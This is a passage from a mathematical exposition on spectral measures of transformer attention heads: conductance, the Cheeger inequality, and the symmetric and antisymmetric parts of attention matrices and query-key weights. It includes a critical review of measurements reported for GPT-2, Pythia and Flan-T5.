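The right-hand half has a short proof. Zha and colleagues minimize the *normalized cut*, which divides the crossing weight by the volume of each side and adds the two quotients. Neither quotient exceeds $\phi(S)$, so the normalized cut is at most $2\phi(S)$. They show that minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing a certain ratio over vectors with only two distinct entries, one for each side of the cut. Allowing the entries to be any real numbers can only lower the minimum of that ratio, which becomes $1 - \sigma_2$. So $1 - \sigma_2$ is at most the smallest normalized cut, and hence at most $2\phi$.

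The left-hand half goes in the other direction, from real numbers back to a cut, and loses some precision. If $1 - \sigma_2$ is 0.01, for example, the conductance can be anything from 0.005 to 0.14. A value of $\sigma_2$ near 1 therefore guarantees a weak cut but gives only a rough estimate of how weak it is.

The inequality holds for cuts weighted by the entries of $A$, although $\sigma_2$ is a singular value of $M$. Using the entries of $M$ as edge weights would produce a different graph with different degrees. In the example, this would change the conductance of the cut after the first token from 0.54 to 0.41.

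### Estimating conductance with a sweep

A *sweep* uses the second singular vectors to choose a small number of promising cuts:

1. Compute the second left and right singular vectors of $M$, $u$ and $v$.
2. Give query $i$ the score $u_i$ and key $j$ the score $v_j/\sqrt{c_j}$.
3. Sort all $2n$ nodes by score.
4. Cut the sorted list at each of its $2n - 1$ gaps and keep the lowest conductance.

For the example, with the scores scaled so that query 1 has a score of 1, the sorted list is:

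| Node | Score | Conductance of the cut below this node |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Key 1 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Query 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Query 3 | −1.09 | 1.00 |
| Key 2 | −1.48 | 1.00 |
| Key 3 | −2.61 | (end of list) |

The sweep tests five of the 31 possible cuts and finds the true minimum of 0.5. Zha and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, which puts positive scores on one side and negative scores on the other. It gives the same cut here.

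A sweep doesn't always find the minimum. The proof of the left-hand half of the Cheeger inequality shows that the best sweep cut has conductance at most $\sqrt{2(1 - \sigma_2)}$, which is at most $2\sqrt{\phi}$. If the true conductance is 0.01, the estimate could be as high as 0.2, and the ratio between them can grow without limit as $\phi$ approaches 0. Dahlem and colleagues estimate conductance with the sweep and report that their estimates stayed within a factor of two on randomized attention matrices.

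They also say that the near-perfect correlation between these estimates and $\sigma_2$ in Pythia-160M confirms the Cheeger inequality. The inequality is a theorem, so it needs no confirmation, and it allows a much looser relationship than this one. Some of the agreement may come from the sweep, which builds its cuts from the singular vectors for $\sigma_2$.

### Uniform causal attention

A causal mask makes some cuts easy to calculate. A *temporal cut* puts the first $t$ queries and the first $t$ keys on one side. The first $t$ queries can attend only to the first $t$ keys, so every crossing edge joins a later query to an earlier key. Let $C$ be the total weight of these edges. The edges within the earlier side have a total weight of $t$ and count twice towards its volume, which gives

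$$\phi(S_t) = \frac{C}{\min\big(2t + C,\ 2(n - t) - C\big)}$$

In the example, $C$ is 1.4 after the first token and 0.9 after the second. The second cut has a conductance of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

Under uniform causal attention, query $i$ gives $1/i$ to each permitted key, so

$$C = t\,u, \qquad u = \frac{1}{t+1} + \frac{1}{t+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

and the conductance is $u/(2 + u)$ whenever the earlier side has the smaller volume. Dahlem and colleagues prove that no temporal cut in uniform causal attention has a conductance below 1/5, however long the text is. A compact version of the argument treats early and late cuts separately.

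If $t$ is at most $n/2$, the sum $u$ has at least $n/2$ terms, each at least $1/n$, so $u$ is at least 1/2. Dividing $C$ by the volume of the earlier side gives $u/(2 + u)$, which is then at least 1/5. Dividing by the smaller of the two volumes gives a value at least as large.

If $t > n/2$, each later query gives more than half of its attention to the first $t$ keys. So $C > (n - t)/2$, and the ratio of $C$ to the later side's volume is more than 1/3.

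The constant 1/5 is convenient rather than exact. In long texts, the weakest temporal cut falls about 32% of the way through, where the two volumes are equal, and its conductance approaches 0.364. The conductance can be lower in short texts. With three tokens and uniform attention, the cut after the first token has a conductance of 5/17, or about 0.29.

The lower bound applies only to cuts that divide queries and keys at the same position. In a long text with uniform causal attention, grouping the first 45% of the queries with the first 21.5% of the keys gives a conductance of about 0.25, below 0.364. The conductance of the whole graph is therefore at most about 0.25, and the proof doesn't rule out a value below 1/5.

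### Attention within a window

The result is very different if each token attends equally to itself and the $w - 1$ tokens before it. Only the first $w - 1$ queries after a cut can reach back across it. Dahlem and colleagues bound the conductance of a temporal cut by

$$\phi(S_t) \le \frac{w}{\min(t,\ n - t)}$$

so for cuts near the middle of the text it shrinks in proportion to $w/n$.

For a cut in the middle of the text, the first query after the cut places a share $(w - 1)/w$ of its attention on keys before the cut, the next places $(w - 2)/w$, and so on, for a total of exactly $C = (w - 1)/2$. With a window of 10 tokens, $C$ is 4.5 regardless of text length, so the conductance of the middle cut falls from 0.047 for 100 tokens to 0.0045 for 1,000. By the Cheeger inequality, $\sigma_2$ must be at least 0.99 in the longer text.

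### Concentration and separation

Conductance is 1, the highest possible value, when every query puts all its attention on one shared token. Any set of queries that leaves out that token has no edges within it, so all of its weight crosses the cut. This is the most concentrated pattern possible, yet Dahlem and colleagues interpret low conductance as a sign of over-concentrated attention, in which too few tokens receive too much.

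The second singular value of this head is 0, the same as for uniform attention without a mask. An identity that Zha and colleagues use to relate their method to correspondence analysis, a statistical technique for tables of counts, explains why. Subtracting the contribution of the largest singular value of $M$ leaves a remainder with the entries

$$\frac{A_{ij} - c_j/n}{\sqrt{c_j}}$$

and its largest singular value is $\sigma_2$. Since $c_j/n$ is the average weight that queries give to key $j$, the remainder measures how far each row of $A$ differs from the average row. So $\sigma_2$ is 0 exactly when all rows are the same, whether they are concentrated or spread out. Under a causal mask, the rows can match only if every token attends solely to the first.

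Five invented attention heads, each with four queries and no mask, show the effects of concentration and grouping separately. The calculation leaves out keys that receive no attention.

| Attention pattern | $\sigma_2$ | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Every query attends equally to all four keys | 0 | 0.50 |
| Every query attends only to one shared key | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two queries attend only to key 1, two only to key 2 | 1 | 0 |
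| The same, with half of all attention moved to a shared key 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| The same, with 80% of all attention moved to key 3 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The second and third heads are equally concentrated row by row, since each query attends to a single key, but their conductances are at opposite ends of the scale. Low conductance requires groups of queries that attend to separate groups of keys. A sink tends to raise conductance because queries from different groups all attend to it.

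Zha and colleagues considered a similar situation in document clustering, where two topics can share a set of words. They built a test matrix with two clusters and added dense rows and columns to represent the overlap. The second singular vectors separated the overlap from both clusters. For the last two heads in the table, the shared key has a score of exactly 0, midway between the groups.

The same effect can be calculated for causal heads. Suppose every token after the first puts at least a share $m$ of its attention on the first token. That token is on the earlier side of every temporal cut, so $C$ is at least $m(n - t)$, and the formula for temporal cuts gives

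$$\phi(S_t) \ge \frac{m}{2 - m}$$

With $m = 1/3$, this equals 1/5. A head in which every later token gives at least a third of its attention to the first token therefore can't fall below the floor at any temporal cut. If half the attention stays in the 10-token window from before and the other half goes to the first token, the value at the middle cut of a 1,000-token text rises from 0.0045 to about 0.34.

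Dahlem and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem about window attention, where the weak cut comes from locality. The theorem doesn't show that concentrating attention on a few shared tokens creates a weak cut, and the sink calculation shows the opposite for temporal cuts.

### How many heads fall below the floor

Dahlem and colleagues measured temporal cuts in three small language models. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have only a decoder, the part of a transformer that writes text. Flan-T5 also has an encoder, which reads the input separately and passes information to the decoder. The texts came from the hallucination benchmarks HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA and had at least 32 tokens. For each model and benchmark, the researchers used up to 50 texts and every layer and head, which gave 7,200 matrices each for GPT-2 and Pythia and 2,400 for Flan-T5's decoder. They computed every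 temporal cut exactly, using the entries of $A$ as weights, so the results don't depend on a sweep.

| Model | Benchmark | Heads with a cut below 1/5 | Average lowest conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | HaluEval | 18% | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | MedHallu | 19% | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | TruthfulQA | 19% | 0.45 |
| Pythia-160M | HaluEval | 51% | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | MedHallu | 63% | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | TruthfulQA | 45% | 0.29 |
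| Flan-T5 decoder | HaluEval | 80% | 0.11 |
| Flan-T5 decoder | MedHallu | 82% | 0.09 |

No Flan-T5 decoder text from TruthfulQA was long enough to include. The percentages count each head once per text, so the same head can be below the floor for one text and above it for another.

The differences between the models are much larger than the sampling error. Heads within one text are not independent, so Dahlem and colleagues resampled whole texts to get their 95% confidence intervals. The widest, for Pythia on TruthfulQA, runs from 40% to 50%. However, the differences hold only for the share of heads. The conductance ranges of GPT-2 and Pythia overlap considerably, so a single head's conductance isn't enough to identify its model.

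Dahlem and colleagues treat the share as a signature of a model's architecture and connect it to how the model encodes word order. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, while Pythia rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. But the study has only one model of each kind, and the models also differ in their training data. A better test would compare models that differ only in position encoding.

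Attention sinks could also explain why GPT-2 has fewer heads below the floor. By the formula for temporal cuts, a cut's conductance can be below 1/5 only if the later tokens give, on average, less than a third of their attention to the tokens before the cut. More of GPT-2's heads may attend strongly to the first token, which comes before every cut. Reporting the attention the first token receives alongside each head's lowest conductance would show whether this is the case.

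Text length may matter too. The 1/5 floor doesn't depend on length, but the conductance of a window head, which always attends to the last few tokens, falls as the text gets longer. Such a head can drop below the floor in a long text without changing its behaviour. MedHallu has the longest answers of the three benchmarks and the highest share for Pythia, although Dahlem and colleagues didn't test whether length was the reason.

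The percentages depend heavily on the choice of edge weights. Another version of the paper uses the entries of $M$ as weights and gives shares of 36–42% for GPT-2, 55–70% for Pythia and 79–82% for Flan-T5's decoder. The order of the models is the same, but GPT-2's share is about twice as high. The figures based on $A$ are the right ones to compare with 1/5, because the proof of the floor uses those weights.

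The floor is a useful reference point based on uniform attention, but a trained head below it isn't necessarily faulty. A head that copies information from the previous token has a conductance of 0 when it works perfectly, and about four-fifths of the measurements in Flan-T5's decoder are below 1/5.

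## The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of attention

The bipartite graph represents attention as an undirected graph by giving each token two nodes. Most other work keeps one node per token and averages the attention matrix with its transpose. This averaging discards the antisymmetric part of the matrix. How much information is lost depends on whether the head has a causal mask.

### The split

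Any square matrix $X$ is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

$$X_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(X + X^\top), \qquad X_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(X - X^\top)$$

Entries on opposite sides of the diagonal are equal in $X_s$ and have opposite signs in $X_a$, whose diagonal is zero. For the normalized operator $M$ of the three-token example,

$$M_s \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & 0.26 & 0.19 \\ 0.26 & 0.28 & 0.21 \\ 0.19 & 0.21 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_a \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.26 & -0.19 \\ 0.26 & 0 & -0.21 \\ 0.19 & 0.21 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

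The two parts are orthogonal, in the sense that multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives zero. To see why, take any symmetric matrix $S$ and any antisymmetric matrix $K$. The positions $(i, j)$ and $(j, i)$ together contribute

$$S_{ij}K_{ij} + S_{ji}K_{ji} = S_{ij}(K_{ij} + K_{ji}) = 0$$

and the diagonal contributes nothing because $K_{ii} = 0$. Pythagoras' theorem therefore applies to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries:

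$$\|X\|^2 = \|X_s\|^2 + \|X_a\|^2$$

For $M$ this is 1.193 = 0.895 + 0.298.

It also follows that $X_s$ is the symmetric matrix nearest to $X$, a result that Fan and Hoffman published in 1955. For any symmetric $S$, the difference $X - S$ is the sum of $X_s - S$, which is symmetric, and $X_a$, which is antisymmetric. So

$$\|X - S\|^2 = \|X_s - S\|^2 + \|X_a\|^2$$

Only the first term depends on $S$, and it is zero when $S = X_s$ and positive otherwise. The norm of $X_a$ is therefore the distance from $X$ to the nearest symmetric matrix.

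### Four symmetric objects

Papers on "symmetric" attention can mean any of four different matrices. Three of them come from the attention matrix and change with the text. The fourth comes from the model's weights and is the same for every text. It is the symmetric part of the query–key matrix $W_{qk} = W_q W_k^\top$, where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the learned matrices that produce a head's queries and keys. (Despite the letter, $W_{qk}$ is unrelated to the symmetrized attention $W$.)

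| Object | What it describes | Eigenvalues in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $W$, the symmetric part of $A$ | Attention between two tokens, with both directions pooled | 1.26, 0.05, −0.01 |
| $M_s$, the symmetric part of $M$ | The same after dividing by the square roots of received attention | 0.91, 0.26, 0.08 |
| The bipartite graph of $M$ | All of $M$, with queries and keys as separate nodes | ±1, ±0.42, ±0.14 |
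| The symmetric part of $W_{qk}$ | How the head scores features that two tokens share | Depends on the weights, not on $A$ |

An entry of $W$ doesn't show whether attention between two tokens is mutual or one-way. The entry is the same when each token attends to the other with weight 0.4 as when one attends with weight 0.8 and the other with weight 0. In a causal head, attention between different tokens is always one-way.

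$M_s$ isn't a rescaled version of $W$, because the order of symmetrizing and normalizing matters. The entry for the first two tokens is 0.26 in $M_s$, but symmetrizing first and then dividing by the degrees of $W$ gives 0.35.

The bipartite graph involves no averaging at all, so its symmetry costs no information.

### Does the symmetric part measure capacity?

Dahlem and colleagues interpret $M_s$ as governing a head's routing capacity, meaning how easily attention can carry information between queries and keys, and $M_a$ as encoding direction. They measure capacity with conductance and the second singular value $\sigma_2$ of $M$.

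A head with three tokens and no mask is enough to test this. Suppose each token attends only to the next one in a ring, so that 1 attends to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. In a second head, each token divides its attention equally between the other two. Every token receives a total of 1 in both heads, so $M = A$, and the symmetric parts are identical:

$$M_s = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

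But $\sigma_2$ is 1 for the ring and 0.5 for the second head. The conductance is 0 for the ring, whose bipartite graph has three separate pieces, and 1/3 for the second head. The two heads have the same symmetric part but differ in both measures, so the symmetric part can't determine capacity.

Dahlem and colleagues note that conductance and $\sigma_2$ are not functions of $M_s$ alone, which contradicts the simpler split between the roles of the symmetric and antisymmetric parts in the rest of their paper. They measure capacity on the bipartite graph, so it depends on the whole of $M$. The eigenvalues of $M_s$ give only a lower bound, because by another classical inequality the $k$-th largest eigenvalue never exceeds the $k$-th singular value of $M$, as the table above shows for the three-token example.

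### Causal heads can be recovered from their symmetric part

In a causal head, the mask fixes the direction of each link, so $A$ can be recovered exactly from its symmetric part $W$ by doubling the entries below the diagonal, setting those above it to zero and leaving the diagonal unchanged. For example, if the entry of $W$ for tokens 1 and 2 is 0.4, then token 2 attends to token 1 with weight 0.8, because token 1 cannot attend to later tokens.

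The same steps turn $M_s$ back into $M$. Column $j$ of $M$ sums to $\sqrt{c_j}$, where $c_j$ is the received attention, so multiplying each column by its sum gives $A$. In the example, the first column of $M$ is (0.65, 0.52, 0.39), which sums to about 1.55, and multiplying the column by that sum gives (1, 0.8, 0.6).

Symmetrizing a causal head therefore loses no information if one keeps the full matrix and the order of the tokens, but keeping only the eigenvalues does lose information. For example, one causal head might have the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4), and another the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). The matrices $W$ for these two heads have the same eigenvalues, because the second head is the first with tokens 2 and 3 renumbered. This loss is related to a theorem of Dahlem and colleagues about measures that give the same value for a matrix and its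 transpose.

Without a mask, the averaging loses information. Each row of $A$ must still sum to 1, which limits what the missing part can be. For two tokens, this is enough to recover $A$. For three, one number remains unknown, namely how much more attention circulates around the ring of tokens in one direction than in the other. In general, $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ numbers remain unknown for $n$ tokens. For 100 tokens, that is 4,851 of the 9,900 numbers needed to specify $A$, or about half.

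### The asymmetry coefficient

Dahlem and colleagues summarize the antisymmetric part with the asymmetry coefficient

$$G = \frac{\|M_a\|}{\|M\|}$$

(they also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero). $G$ is the relative distance from $M$ to the nearest symmetric matrix. Writing out the squares in $\|M_a\|^2$ gives a more revealing form:

$$G^2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}M_{ji}}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}\right)$$

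The numerator multiplies each weight by the weight in the opposite direction. Under a causal mask one of the two is always zero, unless $i = j$. Only the diagonal is left, so

$$G = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \delta}{2}}$$

where $\delta$ is the diagonal's share of the total squared weight in $M$. In the three-token example the diagonal accounts for 0.597 of 1.193, exactly half, and $G$ is 0.5.

$G$ in a causal head therefore measures how much tokens attend to themselves. It is 0 if every token attends only to itself, which Dahlem and colleagues call temporal isolation, and it rises as weight moves off the diagonal. It doesn't depend on where that weight goes. For example, in a text of 1,000 tokens, every token might attend only to the first token in one head, while in another every token after the first attends only to the one before it. Both heads have a $G$ of about 0.707, although $\sigma_2$ is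 0 for the first head and 1 for the second.

Dahlem and colleagues report a $G$ of about 0.5 to 0.65 for Pythia, which by this formula means that about 50% to 16% of the squared weight lies on the diagonal. The causal mask prevents two tokens from attending to each other, so a fall in the $G$ of a causal head means that its tokens are attending more to themselves, relative to the rest of the normalized matrix.

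$G$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707. Dahlem and colleagues give this bound for causal matrices that are constant along each diagonal, but it holds for every attention matrix, with or without a mask, because the products $M_{ij}M_{ji}$ are never negative. The three-token ring reaches the bound. A causal softmax head can only come close, because its first token always attends to itself.

They also give a lower bound on $G$ for heads with an attention sink. If every later token gives at least a share $m$ of its attention to the first, then $G$ is at least $m/2$, however long the text. They state this for row-stochastic matrices, but $M$ generally isn't row-stochastic, and the bound can fail for it. Suppose each later token in a 1,000-token text gives half of its attention to the first token and half to itself. The bound is then 0.25. The coefficient is 0.50 when calculated from $A$,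 but only 0.02 when calculated from $M$, because normalization divides the sink's column by about 22 and raises each later token's weight on itself from 0.5 to 0.71. So a head with a strong sink can have a low $G$, and describing it as "temporal isolation" would be misleading.

### Symmetry without a mask

In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, tokens can attend to each other, so the products in the formula for $G$ include attention in both directions. A low $G$ in such a model can therefore reflect how tokens relate.

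Dahlem and colleagues treat $G = 0$ as normal in encoders and compatible with any pattern off the diagonal. The condition is stricter than that, because it requires every token to receive the same total attention. As shown earlier, $M$ sends the vector $\sqrt{c}$ to the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$. Since the columns of $M$ sum to $\sqrt{c_j}$, its transpose sends $\mathbf{1}$ back to $\sqrt{c}$. If $M = M^\top$, then $M$ swaps the two vectors:

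$$M(\mathbf{1} - \sqrt{c}) = -(\mathbf{1} - \sqrt{c})$$

Softmax without a mask makes every entry of $M$ positive, and a positive matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 1 can't also have the eigenvalue −1. So $\mathbf{1} - \sqrt{c}$ must be zero, and every $c_j$ is 1.

So symmetric scores don't guarantee symmetric attention. The earlier two-token head with $K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ has symmetric scores, but softmax divides the first row of $K$ by 5 and the second by 2. The first token therefore gives the second a weight of 0.2, while the second gives the first 0.5, and $G$ is 0.13. A study of a model's weights and a study of its attention matrices can thus find different degrees of symmetry and both be correct.

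### Symmetry in the query–key weights

If $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, the head's score for a pair of tokens is, up to a constant factor,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{qk}\, x_j$$

The symmetric part of $W_{qk}$ contributes the same amount to $s_{ij}$ and $s_{ji}$. The antisymmetric part contributes equal and opposite amounts, and nothing to a token's score with itself.

Each eigenvector of the symmetric part is a direction in the space of token vectors, which one can think of as a feature. When two tokens share the feature, a positive eigenvalue raises their score and a negative one lowers it, so "similarity" is an accurate description only where the eigenvalues are positive. The antisymmetric part acts on pairs of features. For example, it might raise the score when the query is a verb and the key is a noun, and lower it by the same amount when the roles are reversed.

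The singular values of the weights don't determine how symmetric $W_{qk}$ is. Take two-dimensional queries and keys with $W_q = I$. If $W_k = I$, then $W_{qk}$ is the identity matrix, which is symmetric. If $W_k$ is a rotation by 90 degrees, $W_{qk}$ is antisymmetric. The singular values of $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_{qk}$ are all 1 in both cases. So the outliers that Dewage and colleagues found in trained query and key matrices are evidence of learned structure, but not of symmetry or direction. The eigenvalues of $W_{qk}$ do differ between the two cases. They are both 1 for the identity and $\pm i$ for the rotation, because symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues and antisymmetric ones have imaginary eigenvalues.

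### How the training objective shapes the weights

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) traces the structure of $W_{qk}$ to how a model is trained. In *autoregressive* training, which most text-generating models use, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In *bidirectional* training, the model predicts hidden tokens from the context on both sides.

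Their argument starts from the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, it adds a multiple of the matrix $x_i x_j^\top$ to $W_{qk}$:

$$\Delta W_{qk} \propto \sum_i \sum_{j \in C_i} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of tokens that the model can use to predict token $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is a number that depends on how token $j$ affects the prediction error.

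The objective determines which pairs appear in the sum. Suppose $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and every $\beta$ is 1. In autoregressive training only the first token can help to predict the second, which gives the update on the left. In bidirectional training each also helps to predict the other, which gives the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

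The second update is symmetric because $\beta_{12}$ and $\beta_{21}$ are equal. Saponati and colleagues argue that the two values are similar enough in practice for each pair to contribute an approximately symmetric update, so symmetry builds up during training.

The derivation leaves out the softmax and treats $W_{qk}$ as if training changed it directly, when training changes $W_q$ and $W_k$ separately. It also ignores that a hidden token usually enters the model as a placeholder, so the two updates for a pair don't start from quite the same vectors.

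They predict that autoregressive training produces *column dominance*, in which more columns than rows of $W_{qk}$ have unusually large norms. This prediction does not concern the antisymmetric part. A token in position $k$ of an $N$-token text helps to predict $N - k$ later tokens and is predicted from $k - 1$ earlier ones. In a text of 10 tokens, the second token helps to predict eight others and is predicted from only one. Words that tend to come early therefore serve mostly as context. In bidirectional training the two expected counts are equal for every word. They would also be equal in autoregressive training if every word were equally likely to appear in every position, so the effect depends on the order of words in real text.

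When one token $y$ is the context for many others, the update is a weighted sum of their vectors times $y^\top$. Column $k$ of the update is proportional to entry $k$ of $y$, so a context vector with one very large entry makes one column very large. For a sum of (1, 1) and a context vector of (3, 0), the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with column norms of 4.24 and 0 and row norms of 3 and 3.

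The formal argument for column dominance has two weak points. First, it relies on a column having a larger expected squared norm than a row, which holds only for rows where the predicted tokens' vectors vary less than average. For the other rows the column's is smaller, and the squared norms of all the columns always add up to the same total as those of all the rows. Second, it uses a lemma that, of two distributions with the same mean, the one with the larger variance is more likely to produce large values. This is true of normal distributions but not in general. For example, a variable that is equally likely to be 1 or −1 has a variance of 1 and never exceeds 5, while one that is 10 or −10 with a probability of 0.1% each, and otherwise 0, has a variance of only 0.2 but sometimes exceeds 5. The case for column dominance therefore rests mainly on measurements.

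### Measuring symmetry and directionality

Saponati and colleagues define two scores for a square matrix $X$. The symmetry score compares its two parts:

$$s = 2\,\frac{\|X_s\|^2 - \|X_a\|^2}{\|X\|^2}$$

By this formula, $s$ is 2 for a symmetric matrix and −2 for an antisymmetric one. It is close to 0 for a large matrix of independent random weights, because the symmetric and antisymmetric parts are about equally large. It contains the same information as the asymmetry coefficient $G$, since $s = 2(1 - 2G^2)$. The ceiling on $G$ for attention matrices keeps their $s$ from being negative, but weight matrices can have entries of either sign, so their $s$ can be anywhere from −2 to 2.

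The directionality score first adds up the norms of all unusually long rows and calls the total $r$. It does the same for columns to get $c$, and then calculates

$$d = \frac{r - c}{r + c}$$

A row or column counts as unusually long if its norm exceeds the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations. The score is negative when columns dominate.

The score $d$ is 0 for antisymmetric matrices as well as symmetric ones, because transposing an antisymmetric matrix only changes its signs and so its rows and columns have the same norms. Despite its name, the score therefore doesn't measure the antisymmetric part. Column dominance is also different from an attention sink, because the columns of $W_{qk}$ correspond to entries of the token vectors and not to tokens. Dahlem and colleagues cite this work as showing that autoregressive training makes attention antisymmetric, but the measurements are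 of the weights in $W_{qk}$.

Saponati and colleagues calculated both scores for every layer of many published models and took the median for each model. The models included BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, Llama 3, Phi and Mistral, as well as vision and audio models. Encoder-only models were less directional than decoder-only ones and consistently more symmetric. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, showed a similar pattern with less directionality overall.

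Published encoders and decoders also differ in size and training data, so Saponati and colleagues trained their own 12-layer models in both modes on Jigsaw (online comments), Wikipedia and Red Pajama (a large collection of web text). Both scores started at zero, and the same differences emerged during training on all three datasets. In the encoders, later layers became more symmetric than earlier ones and settled sooner. The decoders ended with little symmetry, and some of their middle layers were strongly antisymmetric. This is better evidence for the influence of training than the comparison of published models, although the two modes differ in the mask as well as the objective.

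It is less clear how these results carry over to attention. The $W_{qk}$ of a layer is the sum over all its heads, but softmax acts on each head separately. If two heads had opposite antisymmetric parts, those parts would cancel in the sum and make the layer look symmetric, even if neither head is. Llama 3 and Mistral also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, and $W_{qk}$ does not include this rotation.

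### Starting from symmetric weights

If encoders become symmetric anyway, it might help to start them that way. Saponati and colleagues tested this by training encoders with 4 and 12 layers, with and without a symmetric initial $W_{qk}$ in each layer. The time saved in the table is the share of training epochs (passes through the data) still remaining when the symmetrically initialized model matched the ordinary model's final loss.

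| Layers | Dataset | Final loss, ordinary | Final loss, symmetric | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

Symmetric initialization lowered the loss in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the 12-layer model on Jigsaw, which did slightly worse. The benefit was much smaller in the deeper models. On Wikipedia, the loss fell by 17% with 4 layers and by 4% with 12. It is therefore uncertain whether large models would gain anything, and Saponati and colleagues say this needs further research.

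The weights lost some of their symmetry during training but still ended up more symmetric than randomly initialized weights. The benefit may not come from symmetry alone. For instance, if $W_q$ and $W_k$ start out equal, $W_{qk}$ is symmetric but also has no negative eigenvalues, so tokens initially attend more to similar tokens. A comparison with symmetric weights that have eigenvalues of both signs would separate the two effects. Trockman and Kolter had earlier improved image classifiers by starting $W_{qk}$ close to the identity matrix, which has both properties.

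### Symmetrizing the scores

Another option is to average the scores before the softmax. *Attention Graphons* (Deberaldini Netto, Eliasof and Ruiz, 2026) does this for graph transformers, which apply attention to the nodes of a graph such as a molecule. The paper examines whether attention approaches a stable pattern as the graph grows. It represents that pattern with a *graphon*, which describes the limit of a sequence of dense undirected graphs and so has to be symmetric. It uses scores rather than attention weights because the weights in a row must sum to 1, so they would shrink towards zero in larger graphs whatever the model had learned.

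They give four reasons for the averaging. A model that uses the same weights for queries and keys has symmetric scores anyway. Earlier studies found that symmetric attention tends to train more efficiently without losing performance. Theoretical work on transformers often makes the same simplification. In their own measurements on trained models, the averaging appeared to discard only limited information, and a negligible amount on some datasets. This last reason is the most relevant to a model already trained with separate queries and keys, since the others show only that symmetric attention is possible or convenient.

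One difficulty is that different scores can produce the same attention. Softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, but averaging with the transpose doesn't. Take two tokens with the scores

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both divide their attention equally. The symmetrized scores are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and after the softmax both tokens put 0.73 of their attention on the second. Deberaldini Netto and colleagues prove that the attention can be recovered exactly from their graph, but this refers to the attention that the symmetrized scores produce, which may differ from the model's own. Subtracting each row's mean before averaging would remove the ambiguity.

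The method also needs care with causal models. Averaging a finite score with a masked score of minus infinity gives minus infinity, so symmetrizing after masking would erase all attention between different tokens. Symmetrizing before masking would include scores that the model never uses.

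## Hidden states as signals on the attention graph

The spectra so far describe where attention goes, but not what the tokens contain. A token's *hidden state* is the vector that represents it as it enters a layer. *Graph signal processing* combines the attention graph with these hidden states. It treats numbers attached to a graph's nodes as a signal and measures how sharply that signal changes along the edges.

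The main studies of this kind on language models are by one researcher, Noël, who compared active with passive sentences in one study. *Geometry of Reason* compares valid with invalid mathematical proofs, and *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) looks for traces of a model's training history.

### From a layer to a spectrum

The recipe has four steps:

1. Symmetrize each head's attention matrix, then average the results over all heads in the layer to get one matrix $W$.
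2. Form the Laplacian $L = D - W$.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of $L$ and order them from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest.
4. Express the hidden states in terms of these eigenvectors, by computing $\hat{X} = U^\top X$. Here $X$ has one row per token and $U$ has the eigenvectors as its columns.

Row $m$ of $\hat{X}$ shows how much of eigenvector $m$ the hidden states contain, and the row's squared length is the *energy* at that eigenvector. The energies add up to the total squared length of the hidden states.

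The eigenvalues act as frequencies. For an eigenvector $u$ of length 1,

$$\lambda = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2$$

so $\lambda$ is small if strongly linked tokens have similar entries in $u$, and large if their entries differ.

In the three-token example, the edges of $W$ have weights of 0.4 (tokens 1 and 2), 0.3 (tokens 1 and 3) and 0.15 (tokens 2 and 3). Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but single numbers are enough here. If the hidden states are 10, 20 and 30, their energy divides as follows:

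| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 85.7% |
| 0.63 | (0.17, 0.61, −0.78) | 6.3% |
| 1.07 | (0.80, −0.54, −0.26) | 8.0% |

The eigenvector for 0.63 mainly contrasts tokens 2 and 3, which have the weakest link. The eigenvector for 1.07 contrasts token 1 with the other two tokens, to which it has the strongest links.

### Four diagnostics

The *Fiedler value* is the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, the measure of connectivity introduced earlier. It is 0.63 in the example and doesn't depend on the hidden states.

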